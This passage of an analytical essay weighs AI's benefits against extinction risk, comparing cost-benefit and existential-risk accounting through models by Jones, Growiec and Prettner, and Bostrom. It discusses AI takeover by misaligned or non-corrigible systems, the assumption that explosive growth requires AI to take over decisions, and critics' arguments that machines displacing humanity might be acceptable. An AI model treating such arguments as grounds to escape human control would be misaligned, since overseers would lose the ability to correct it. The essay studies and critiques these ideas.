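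Shulman and Thornley also recommend cost-benefit analysis to governments because they think the usual longtermist argument for preventing extinction demands too much of people alive now. Longtermists are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, and many of them hold that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. If the loss is that large, even a minuscule cut in existential risk justifies extreme sacrifices by the present generation. A government that followed this argument might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and pay for them by cutting pensions, medical care and parks. Voters wouldn't accept this for long, so a democratic government could neither adopt such a policy nor keep it up. Trying to impose it would also be open to moral objections, and might discredit the longtermists who asked for it.

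Shulman and Thornley believe that little would be lost by taking only the precautions that cost-benefit analysis supports, because the best ones come first and leave less risk for later ones to reduce. Suppose, as they do for illustration, that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread, and that if it does there is a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. The risk is then 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. On its own it would also cut the risk by 0.5 points, but once laboratories are safer it would cut only 0.25. Refuges that would help a few survivors rebuild are an exception, since they do little for most people now alive. But if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term future, that would justify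 spending $1.65 billion a year even on refuges.

The two methods agree here only about spending on precautions. A wastewater monitor costs money but deprives people of little else, whereas delaying a powerful AI could deprive them of medicine it would have invented. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive people now alive of "cures for diseases". Their result supports funding AI safety research under both methods, but it can't show that both would give the same answer about building the AI. The methods give different answers about the hypothetical AI that saves 30 million lives.

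### Where cost-benefit analysis strains

Cost-benefit analysis was developed for decisions about roads, dams and factory regulations. Several of its steps are hard to apply to extinction, starting with putting a price on a life.

That price comes from small risks, often about 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut in risk fairly close to that size. At their lowest price, it is worth less than $4,000 to each American, which people could conceivably pay over a decade. But at the standard price, the same multiplication applied to a 10% risk of death gives $1.18 million per person, more than most people have. The AI in the invented example falls in between, since it adds a 1-in-200 chance of death for everyone. Another mismatch applies however small the risk is. A roofer who accepts higher pay for dangerous work is pricing his own death in a world where his children and his town carry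 on, so his wages don't show what he would pay to prevent everyone from dying at once.

The risk of extinction also weakens the usual defence of adding up gains and losses across different people. Economists argue that if the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company could in principle pay people beforehand for bearing the risk, as the roofer's employer does, but it would have to pay 8 billion people, and those not yet born couldn't take part.

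Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian parliament, discussed this problem in his May 2026 Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He points out that future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate the present generation for protecting them. Their interests affect a cost-benefit analysis only as far as people now alive care about them.

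Philosophers disagree about whether they should count for more. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually taken to be those now alive. Extinction is then terrible because it kills 8 billion people, but the people who would have come later lose nothing, since they never exist. On the total view, only the sum of wellbeing matters, so extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. Leigh finds it hard to believe that such lives have no value.

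Discounting is another difference. Leigh observes that at a discount rate of 5% a year, the life of Christopher Columbus would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. He accepts similar rates for income, since money invested now grows, but not for the survival of future generations. At 7%, one death today counts the same as about 870 deaths a century from now, and at 3%, the same as 19.

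Either choice can reverse the result for the invented AI. Suppose it saves its 20 million lives soon, but its effects on extinction all come thirty years later. Discounted at 3%, the 24 million expected deaths count as only about 10 million, so the AI passes the cost-benefit test. Or suppose it saves 30 million lives, with no discounting, but the analyst also counts 10 billion people who would otherwise be born. A 0.3-percentage-point rise in extinction risk then means 30 million fewer of those future lives in expectation, on top of the 24 million expected deaths, so the AI fails.

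| Version of the case | Balance in millions of lives | Change in existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million lives saved | −4 | +0.3 points |
| 30 million lives saved | +6 | +0.3 points |
| 20 million saved, extinction effects thirty years later, discounted at 3% | +10 | +0.3 points |
| 30 million saved, 10 billion future people also counted | −24 | +0.3 points |

In the version with 30 million lives saved, counting just over 2 billion future people, about as many as are born in fifteen years, would turn the balance negative again. The more future people an analyst counts, the more the sign of the balance depends on whether extinction risk rises or falls. With trillions of them, almost nothing else in the analysis matters, which brings back the extreme demands that Shulman and Thornley wanted to avoid.

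### Fat tails

Even if everyone agreed about prices, discount rates and future people, cost-benefit analysis would have another problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman described for climate change. The analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. In practice, the analyst leaves out losses above some size, assuming they are too unlikely to matter.

Whether she can safely stop depends on how fast the probabilities fall. If a loss ten times as large is always a hundred times as rare, each step towards worse outcomes adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the step before, and she can soon ignore the rest. But if it is only ten times as rare, every step adds the same amount, and the total keeps growing for as long as she continues. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

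Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when experience is limited. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, the analyst has to estimate its width from past observations, which never include many extreme events. She therefore has to average over many possible widths, and the wide ones make disaster more likely. Weitzman combines this with the standard assumption that each further loss hurts more as people get closer to having nothing. He proves that, without a limit on how bad things can get, people should give up an infinite amount today to secure one extra unit of consumption in the future. He calls this the dismal theorem.

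An infinite answer is useless, so Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life but for a whole civilization. The answer is then finite, but it depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. In one of his examples, society faces a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, the same risk that the hypothetical AI adds. If civilization is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption per head, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove that risk. If it is worth 100 times, which is in line with ordinary estimates for one person's life, his formula gives about 33%. Both answers are very large, and the evidence doesn't favour either.

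The economist William Nordhaus thought Weitzman had claimed too much. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that a fat tail isn't enough for Weitzman's theorem to hold. Either the tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk, and the harm must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He considers that last assumption unrealistic. Suppose deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. A society that regarded zero consumption as infinitely bad would pay that to remove any chance of a collision, even one in a hundred billion billion. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of catastrophe when removing them would be extremely expensive.

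Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. It describes how bad the world's prospects are, but a decision depends on how much an action would improve them. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they don't affect which policy is best, however much they add to the expected loss.

For extinction, Nordhaus is right about the infinity. An analyst who counts only present lives can count at most 8 billion deaths, so the total loss is finite. But Weitzman had already said that removing the infinity wouldn't remove the problem, and here he seems to be right too. The result still depends on the probability of something that has never happened and on the value of everything that would be lost. Existential-risk accounting doesn't need that value, because it puts no price on civilization, but it needs the probability just as much.

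Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen nightmare scenarios that might be comparable to climate change in the worst case. He felt that none was nearly as critical as climate change, but admitted that this was perhaps little more than intuition. He reasoned that scientists can estimate the odds of an asteroid strike fairly well from past collisions, while the climate's response to so much carbon dioxide so quickly has no precedent. By that test, advanced AI should worry people at least as much as climate change does, since nobody has observed what happens after a society builds it.

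Weitzman wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis despite the theorem, but not to treat the value of civilization as just another number to look up. When critics focused on technical points, he replied that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular way he had presented them (Weitzman, 2011).

### Leigh's case for keeping the method

Leigh acknowledges these difficulties but still defends cost-benefit analysis. He accepts that the probabilities are not like those for house fires, where long records let insurers set a price. But he argues that abandoning the method would deprive economists of "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss". A government that doesn't use it still has to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, and governments currently spend very little.

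He responds to the problem of pricing lives by arguing that the value of a statistical life was only ever a price for small reductions in risk, which is what most policies offer. He adds that the method already gives striking results on modest moral assumptions. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk is worthwhile under some assumptions, even if future generations are given no weight.

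Leigh also changes what goes into the analysis. He writes the welfare of a society as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

where c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the welfare people get from it, ρ is the discount rate, and E means the average over possible futures. The added term is S_t, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In a recession or a war, consumption falls and later recovers. In an extinction, S_t drops to zero and every later term disappears with it.

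Economists who leave out S_t assume that humanity's survival is certain. Leigh wants them to consider how any powerful new technology affects the yearly chance of extinction, as well as how it affects productivity. A country that doubled both its GDP and its extinction risk would be much worse off than its national accounts suggested. He compares the problem AI poses for economists to a bridge that halves everyone's travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it.

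On this approach, existential-risk accounting supplies one of the inputs to a cost-benefit analysis. That seems the best way to combine the two, and it explains why the accounting is worth doing separately, since an error in the survival term carries through to everything calculated after it. Leigh's formula doesn't settle the discount rate, and he doesn't choose one, though he shows how much depends on it. The formula also allows for accepting some extinction risk in return for enough prosperity. How much risk is acceptable depends on the inputs. Economists have worked through several versions of this trade-off in growth models of AI, as Bostrom has in a paper on when to build superintelligence.

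## How much extinction risk do analyses that count AI's other benefits accept?

In analyses that weigh AI's benefits against extinction, the highest acceptable risk can range from 97% to one in 87,000, depending on the assumptions. Each figure is a cutoff above which building AI would no longer be worthwhile by the analyst's own standard. If the cutoff is 5%, an AI with a 2% chance of killing everyone would be worth building and one with a 10% chance would not, but estimating the actual chance is a separate task.

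### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but could kill everyone in any year it runs. Society chooses how long to run it. If it runs for T years, consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If humanity survives, it keeps the higher consumption forever. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once.

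One more year of AI raises everyone's consumption by g, but adds a chance δ that everyone loses the rest of their life. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life, v, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep the AI running as long as

δ × v ≤ g

He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, based on a value of a statistical life of $10 million spread over 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. A 1% yearly risk from AI is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% the AI adds, so society should switch it on. At a 2% yearly risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society should never switch it on.

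The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because the year is more comfortable and an extra dollar matters less. With a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop the AI once v has risen from 6 to 10. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, the formula for how much welfare people get from consumption. Jones uses a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

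The number γ measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which counts as zero.

When γ is 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of one in three. When γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit, and v rises much faster. It reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption is only 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. When γ is 3, the AI runs for about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

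Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". With log utility, humanity should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1%, but no risk at all if it is 2%, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to tell these two cases apart. The model also implies that people should disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone very poor gains a lot from growth and has a lower v, so she should accept more risk than someone who is already comfortable.

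### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. When society adopts the AI, everyone dies at once with probability δ. Otherwise growth speeds up for good. If U₀ is the total welfare of the future without AI and U_AI is its welfare with an AI that works, the gamble is worth taking when δ is below

δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI

He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He discounts future welfare by 1% a year, after allowing for births.

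When γ is 2, an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify an extinction risk of only about 7%. A year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units of welfare, and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Ordinary growth would close part of that gap, so the future without AI is worth an average of 6.5 units a year after discounting. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 6.5/7.

The cutoff is far higher if the AI also helps people live longer. Suppose it halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The benefit of longer lives has no ceiling like the one on consumption, and Jones notes that longer lives are "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change a person's chance of being alive. Most of the effect remains even if consumption is left out. With 1% discounting and a 1% death rate, the future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of life today. Halving the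 death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A person who cared only about this total would accept up to a 25% extinction risk in exchange for the lower death rate.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
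| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If AI doesn't lengthen lives, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less extinction risk, and the cutoff for infinite consumption falls towards zero as the discount rate does. If AI does lengthen lives, such a planner accepts more risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate to −0.45% after births, the cutoff rises to about 91%, even when γ is 3.

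This happens partly because the model holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. Jones uses another example to show that the result doesn't depend on endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, twice as many people are alive at any time, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction.

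Both examples assume that people would never live longer without the AI. If slower medical research would have doubled lifespans a century later, the AI adds only one century of longer lives. To gain that, a planner who hardly discounts the future would be risking that century and everything after it, so the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk would be much lower.

Jones leaves out the options of spending money to make AI safer or waiting until it is safer. His later work, which Leigh cited, considers such spending. Jones also treats the certain death of 10% of people as equally bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same odds. He acknowledges that many people find the second much worse, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs.

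### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower cutoffs. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The two economists break it into four probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task.
- p₂: given that it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions.
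- p₃: given a takeover, it is misaligned, so its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄: given that its goals are good at first, it is not corrigible, so nobody can correct them if they later turn out to be wrong.

There are two ways to reach doom, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, the first path contributes 12.5% and the second about 6%, for a total of 19%.

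Growiec and Prettner describe several forms that doom could take. The AI's goals might place no value on people, leave out something they need, such as fresh water, or include something that kills them. The AI might not account for the mounting side effects of rapid growth, or might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the world without it. Some of these would kill everyone immediately and others only decades later. Jones's one-off gamble doesn't allow for this difference in timing.

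The good outcome, which they call "cornucopia", is an AI that takes over and keeps looking after people. They expect the economy to grow by 20–30% a year in that case, compared with 1.75% if AI never takes over. They think explosive growth requires a takeover because human decisions would otherwise slow it down. This assumption rules out the option most people would probably choose, an AI that makes them much richer while they remain in charge.

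In the paper's central case, growth is 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5. A planner acting for all of humanity would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the discussion of results give 0.28%.) If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts the AI.

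Changing only the risk aversion gives very different answers:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Shortest acceptable time before certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 (log utility) | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1 because most studies of individual behavior find values in that range. They worry that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the real decision, and that these people's careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks.

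Risk aversion doesn't explain the whole difference from Jones, though. His cutoff with 10% growth is 4.9% when γ is 2, while theirs is 0.001% at the same risk aversion and with faster growth. The rest comes mainly from how good they assume life already is. Their utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where θ is risk aversion and C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive. Welfare is zero at C = 1. The paper doesn't give a number for today's C where it sets up the calculation, but working backwards from the cutoffs gives about 47,000 for every level of risk aversion that allows the check. That looks like a year's consumption in dollars, which would put the minimum needed to stay alive at one dollar a year.

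When θ is 1.5, welfare cannot exceed 2, and a person with C = 47,000 already has 1.99. Infinite wealth could add only half a percent, so the planner won't risk much for it. With these values, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption and everything else in the central case stays the same, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

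The tiny cutoffs are weak evidence that ordinary risk aversion rules out AI. An implied price of 430 years of consumption for one year of life would need a defence, and the paper doesn't include one. Jones's figure is at least based on the compensation people accept for small risks of death.

### Paying to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay to make AI safe. They use log utility, which gives lower estimates than the level of risk aversion they prefer. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

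After discounting, a year of cornucopia is worth an average of about 20.8 units of welfare, so a 10% chance of losing it lowers expected welfare by 2.08 units. With log utility, cutting consumption by 87.5%, to an eighth of its level, lowers welfare by log 8, which is also 2.08 units. The planner would therefore be indifferent between taking the risk and giving up 87.5% of consumption.

The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds. At 30% growth, consumption doubles every 2.3 years, so people who give up seven-eighths of it are always about seven years behind where they would have been. The first few years would be miserable, and impossible in a poor country. But after seven years people would be back at today's standard of living, and after fourteen they would have eight times as much. If growth is that fast, this delay is a small sacrifice for removing a 10% risk of extinction.

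Unlike the cutoff, this result hardly depends on how good life already is. With Jones's value for a year of life, the planner would still pay about 80%. The calculation is weaker in assuming that spending could eliminate the risk. It gives the maximum worth paying to reduce the risk from 10% to zero, but nobody knows whether any amount of spending could do that.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They cite an estimate that around $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, which is so far below what their planner would pay that even large errors in the model wouldn't reverse the conclusion. But they go too far when they claim that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even at the very low p(doom) of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who dismisses the danger. That calculation uses a risk of about 2%, which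 assumes that AI has already taken over. LeCun's own estimate is below 0.01%, mostly because, in their illustration of his view, a takeover is so unlikely.

They give less attention to the possibility that AI would reduce other extinction risks. They accept that AI might design vaccines or enforce nuclear disarmament, which would favour building it, but add that it could also design pathogens or make nuclear escalation easier. They then set the matter aside because they think the danger from AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the dangers it could remove. Ord's figures, which they cite, don't support so large a gap. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves almost seven percentage points for everything else.

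### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from life expectancy and ignores economic growth. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and without a major advance in medicine all of them will die within a century or so. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

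The average person now alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability P, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

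so when P is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The cutoff stays high even if the gain is much smaller than 1,400 years. P could be as high as 50% if superintelligence doubled the time people had left, and 33% if it added 20 years. Gambles like these will look worthwhile in any analysis that adds up years of life without discounting them or giving extra weight to the years people already expect to have.

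Most people would refuse such gambles. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He allows for this with a curved utility function, in which each additional year is worth less than the one before, and takes its curvature, 0.26, from health economics. If lifespans are fixed in advance, this lowers the 97% cutoff only to about 93%. Someone with this curvature would refuse the coin toss but would still accept a 39% chance of immediate death in return for twice as many years. Anyone who finds that reckless needs a higher curvature, and the cutoff is very sensitive to it, falling to 30% at a curvature of 0.9.

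Discounting lowers the cutoff too, because most of those 1,400 years are far away. At 3% a year, they are worth about 33 years of life today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The cutoff is then 1 − 18/33, or roughly 44%.

### How long to wait

Superintelligence could also be launched later, and Bostrom spends most of the paper on when to launch it. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people continue to die in the meantime. With 40 years left on average, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. Another year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 2.5% of the chance that a launch would succeed.

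Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 2.5 percentage points, and deaths before the launch offset about 1.25 points of that gain, so waiting is worthwhile. The gain shrinks each year as the risk falls, while the loss grows because people who die before the launch miss a better chance of benefiting from it. The gain and loss are equal after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 32%, and that is the best time to launch.

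The same calculation with other rates of progress gives:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% |

Very slow and very fast research progress both favour an early launch. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting only lets more people die, and if it achieves a great deal, it is soon finished. In the first row, this way of counting favours an immediate launch even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

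Discounting makes waiting more attractive in this simple version of the model. At 3% a year, the best wait in the 5% row rises from nine years to about fifteen. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, people lose more by waiting, and the best wait falls to about six years. The curved utility function lengthens most waits somewhat.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. The easy problems would run out after a year or so. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some, it is worth speeding up development to reach the pause sooner.

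Testing a system works better than fixing its launch date in advance, because developers can launch early if it keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In Bostrom's model, tests help even though each one barely distinguishes a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The right delay also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live through a ten-year pause, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. People with miserable lives have less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour an earlier launch. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence would favour a later launch, because people could then live through decades of waiting for AI to become safer.

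He warns that a pause might come too early to be useful, push research into secret military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He doesn't claim that his calculations settle what governments should do. He also leaves the impersonal view for later work. That view counts future generations as well, and existential risk becomes its central concern. He notes that his earlier research found that even very long delays could be best on that view if they made an existential catastrophe less likely. The short delays his calculations favour therefore don't show that launching soon would reduce existential risk.

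### Objections to Bostrom's count

One reader responded to the 97% cutoff by proposing a second deal, in which superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Each person's odds are the same as in the original gamble, so the expected years of life are also the same. Yet nearly everyone would call the second deal monstrous. The reader added that the original gamble is worse than the second deal if future generations matter even slightly, because the surviving 3% could rebuild, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so.

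Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models add some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population could differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected results were identical, and that the second deal would leave people with extremely unequal lives.

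The first reply is fair to the paper, but the difficulty remains because one can build the same pair of deals from the later models with a smaller number. In the nine-year example, the launch goes ahead at a 32% risk, and few people would agree to kill 32% of humanity to lengthen everyone else's lives. Anyone who gives the second reply accepts that expected years of life are not all that matters. It is then hard to see why inequality among the survivors should count but not whether anyone survives.

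Other readers objected that living people care about more than their own lifespans. They want their children to do well, and many want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might want an earlier one for hers. That seems reasonable for relatives, but nothing similar offsets a wish for humanity to continue. When readers pressed him, Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view.

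People with even a modest concern for the future would wait longer. In the nine-year example, people would live another 774 years on average if the launch came at the best time. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would halve the risk at launch to 16%.

Some readers also pointed out that death might not be the worst outcome. A superintelligence, or a small group of people in control of one, could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The calculations behind all these cutoffs give extinction a value of zero and assume life with AI is never worse than that. If some possible futures are worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower.

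### The assumptions that move the cutoff

Changing one assumption at a time shows how little the cutoffs have to do with AI itself:

| Starting point | Change | Cutoff before | Cutoff after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, central case | Risk aversion of 1 instead of 1.5 | 0.28% | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner, central case | A year of life worth 6 years of consumption instead of about 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
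| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2 | AI halves the death rate | 4.9% | 29% |
| Jones, infinite consumption and half the deaths, γ = 2 | Discount rate of −0.45% instead of 1% | 30% | 91% |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | 3% discounting | 97% | 44% |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | 20 extra years of life instead of 1,360 | 97% | 33% |

Evidence can narrow some of these choices. Valuing a year of life at hundreds of years of consumption is far outside the usual estimates of the value of a statistical life. Studies of risk aversion mostly rule out log utility as well, though they observe people making decisions about their own savings and jobs, not populations deciding whether to risk extinction. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3 and Jones's value for a year of life, greater wealth justifies an extinction risk of a few per cent at most.

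Cutoffs much above that depend mainly on people living longer. None of the three analyses answers the biological questions of whether AI would greatly extend lifespans and whether medicine could do so without it. Whether to count only people now alive, or to discount the welfare of later generations, is a moral choice that research on wages or medicine cannot settle.

The highest cutoffs also assume that the choice is between AI now and AI never. If a safer AI will be available in ten years, launching today only brings growth and medicine ten years sooner, however long people would live afterwards. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, launching is acceptable at a 50% risk, which is far below the cutoff of 97%. But in his timing model, if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it is better to wait until the risk has fallen to 19%.

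## Should decisions about AI rest on existential risk alone?

A cancer cure hardly changes the probability of an existential catastrophe, so an assessment that measures only that probability leaves the cure out. The much stronger claim that a government should also ignore the cure when deciding whether to slow AI down needs a moral argument, though people sometimes infer it from the assessment alone. The best-known such argument is based on how many people could live in the future.

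### The argument from the size of the future

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with the possible lives lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^23 possible lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If minds can run on computers, he puts the loss at around 10^29 lives per second.

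This looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now could bring their settlement forward by more than years or decades. An existential catastrophe would lose the whole future. If a good future would last a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years, so he concludes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. In steps:

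1. A good life adds the same value whoever lives it and whenever they live.
2. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, the future could contain vastly more good lives than the present.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of that value.
4. Anything else people can do now changes the total by comparatively little.
5. People should do whatever has the highest expected value.
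6. So they should minimise existential risk, whatever else that costs.

The resulting rule, which Bostrom calls "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people pursuing the impartial good.

Maxipok rules out the hypothetical AI that saved 30 million lives but added 0.3 percentage points of existential risk. Anyone who followed the rule strictly would also have to build an AI that lowered existential risk by 0.01 percentage points but caused a billion deaths.

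### People now alive

Someone who takes the person-affecting view rejects the first step, because on that view people who never exist lose nothing. In the same paper, Bostrom considered what would follow. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote, a loss he placed in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but wouldn't override everything else.

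He added that some people now alive might live long enough to share in the settlement of space, and he thought it unwise to put the chance below 1%. Those people could lose an enormous amount through extinction or by dying of old age too soon. They therefore have to balance safety against speed, a trade-off his 2026 paper on timing quantifies.

A defender of maxipok can answer that hardly anyone holds the person-affecting view consistently. Different policies lead people to have different children, so within a century or two they produce an entirely different population. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, and it leaks in 2200. If the people it sickens still have lives worth living, the government has made none of them worse off, because they would never have been born under a more careful policy. Most people still think the government did something wrong. But one can accept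 that future people count for something without accepting Bostrom's first step, on which they count so much that nothing else matters. The case for spending on precautions doesn't depend on that step either, as Shulman and Thornley showed with their calculation for present Americans.

### If the machines carry on

Some critics of delaying AI accept that future lives count in full but deny that an AI takeover would prevent them. Machines that displaced humanity could settle the galaxies, and a utilitarian who gives no special weight to any species should count the machines' wellbeing too. These critics conclude that the usual case for delay isn't utilitarian, because it depends on an unstated preference for the human species as such.

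They also argue that concern for actual people often favours speed. Suppose that AI brings a 2% chance of catastrophe and a ten-year pause would halve it. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause. In return, everyone would avoid a 1% chance of being killed by AI. The comparison assumes that, without the pause, AI would have prevented all of those deaths from the first day. That is very optimistic, but speed would still be favoured if AI prevented more than about 12% of them. The case for speed is weaker if the danger is greater. A pause that cut the risk from 20% to 10% would be worthwhile even if AI could have prevented all 680 million deaths.

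Opponents of the utilitarian argument say that the machines might not be conscious, or might be conscious but fill the universe with things that humans would find worthless. A new human generation is much less likely to do that, because it shares most of its parents' values. Defenders of the argument reply that nobody has good evidence about the goals of future AI, so people shouldn't assume that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one.

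Bostrom's arithmetic makes that position hard to defend. If a machine civilization would on average be worth half as much as a human one, each percentage point of takeover risk still loses half a percent of the future's value, or five million years of it. If it would be worth 99% as much, the loss is still 100,000 years. A utilitarian would therefore accept a ten-year pause that removed one percentage point of risk, unless she expected the machines' future to be at least as good as the human one. The critics who call the uncertainty symmetrical come close to asserting that it would be. They are right that advocates of delay seldom argue about how the two futures compare in value, and that anyone who relies on the size of the future has to.

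### Constant risk and the time of perils

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk is less valuable if the risk is high. Many people who think the risk is high, such as 20% a century, believe this makes reducing it astronomically valuable. Thorstad questions the arithmetic behind that view, not its moral premises.

Suppose that each century is worth one unit if humanity survives it, and that the risk is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

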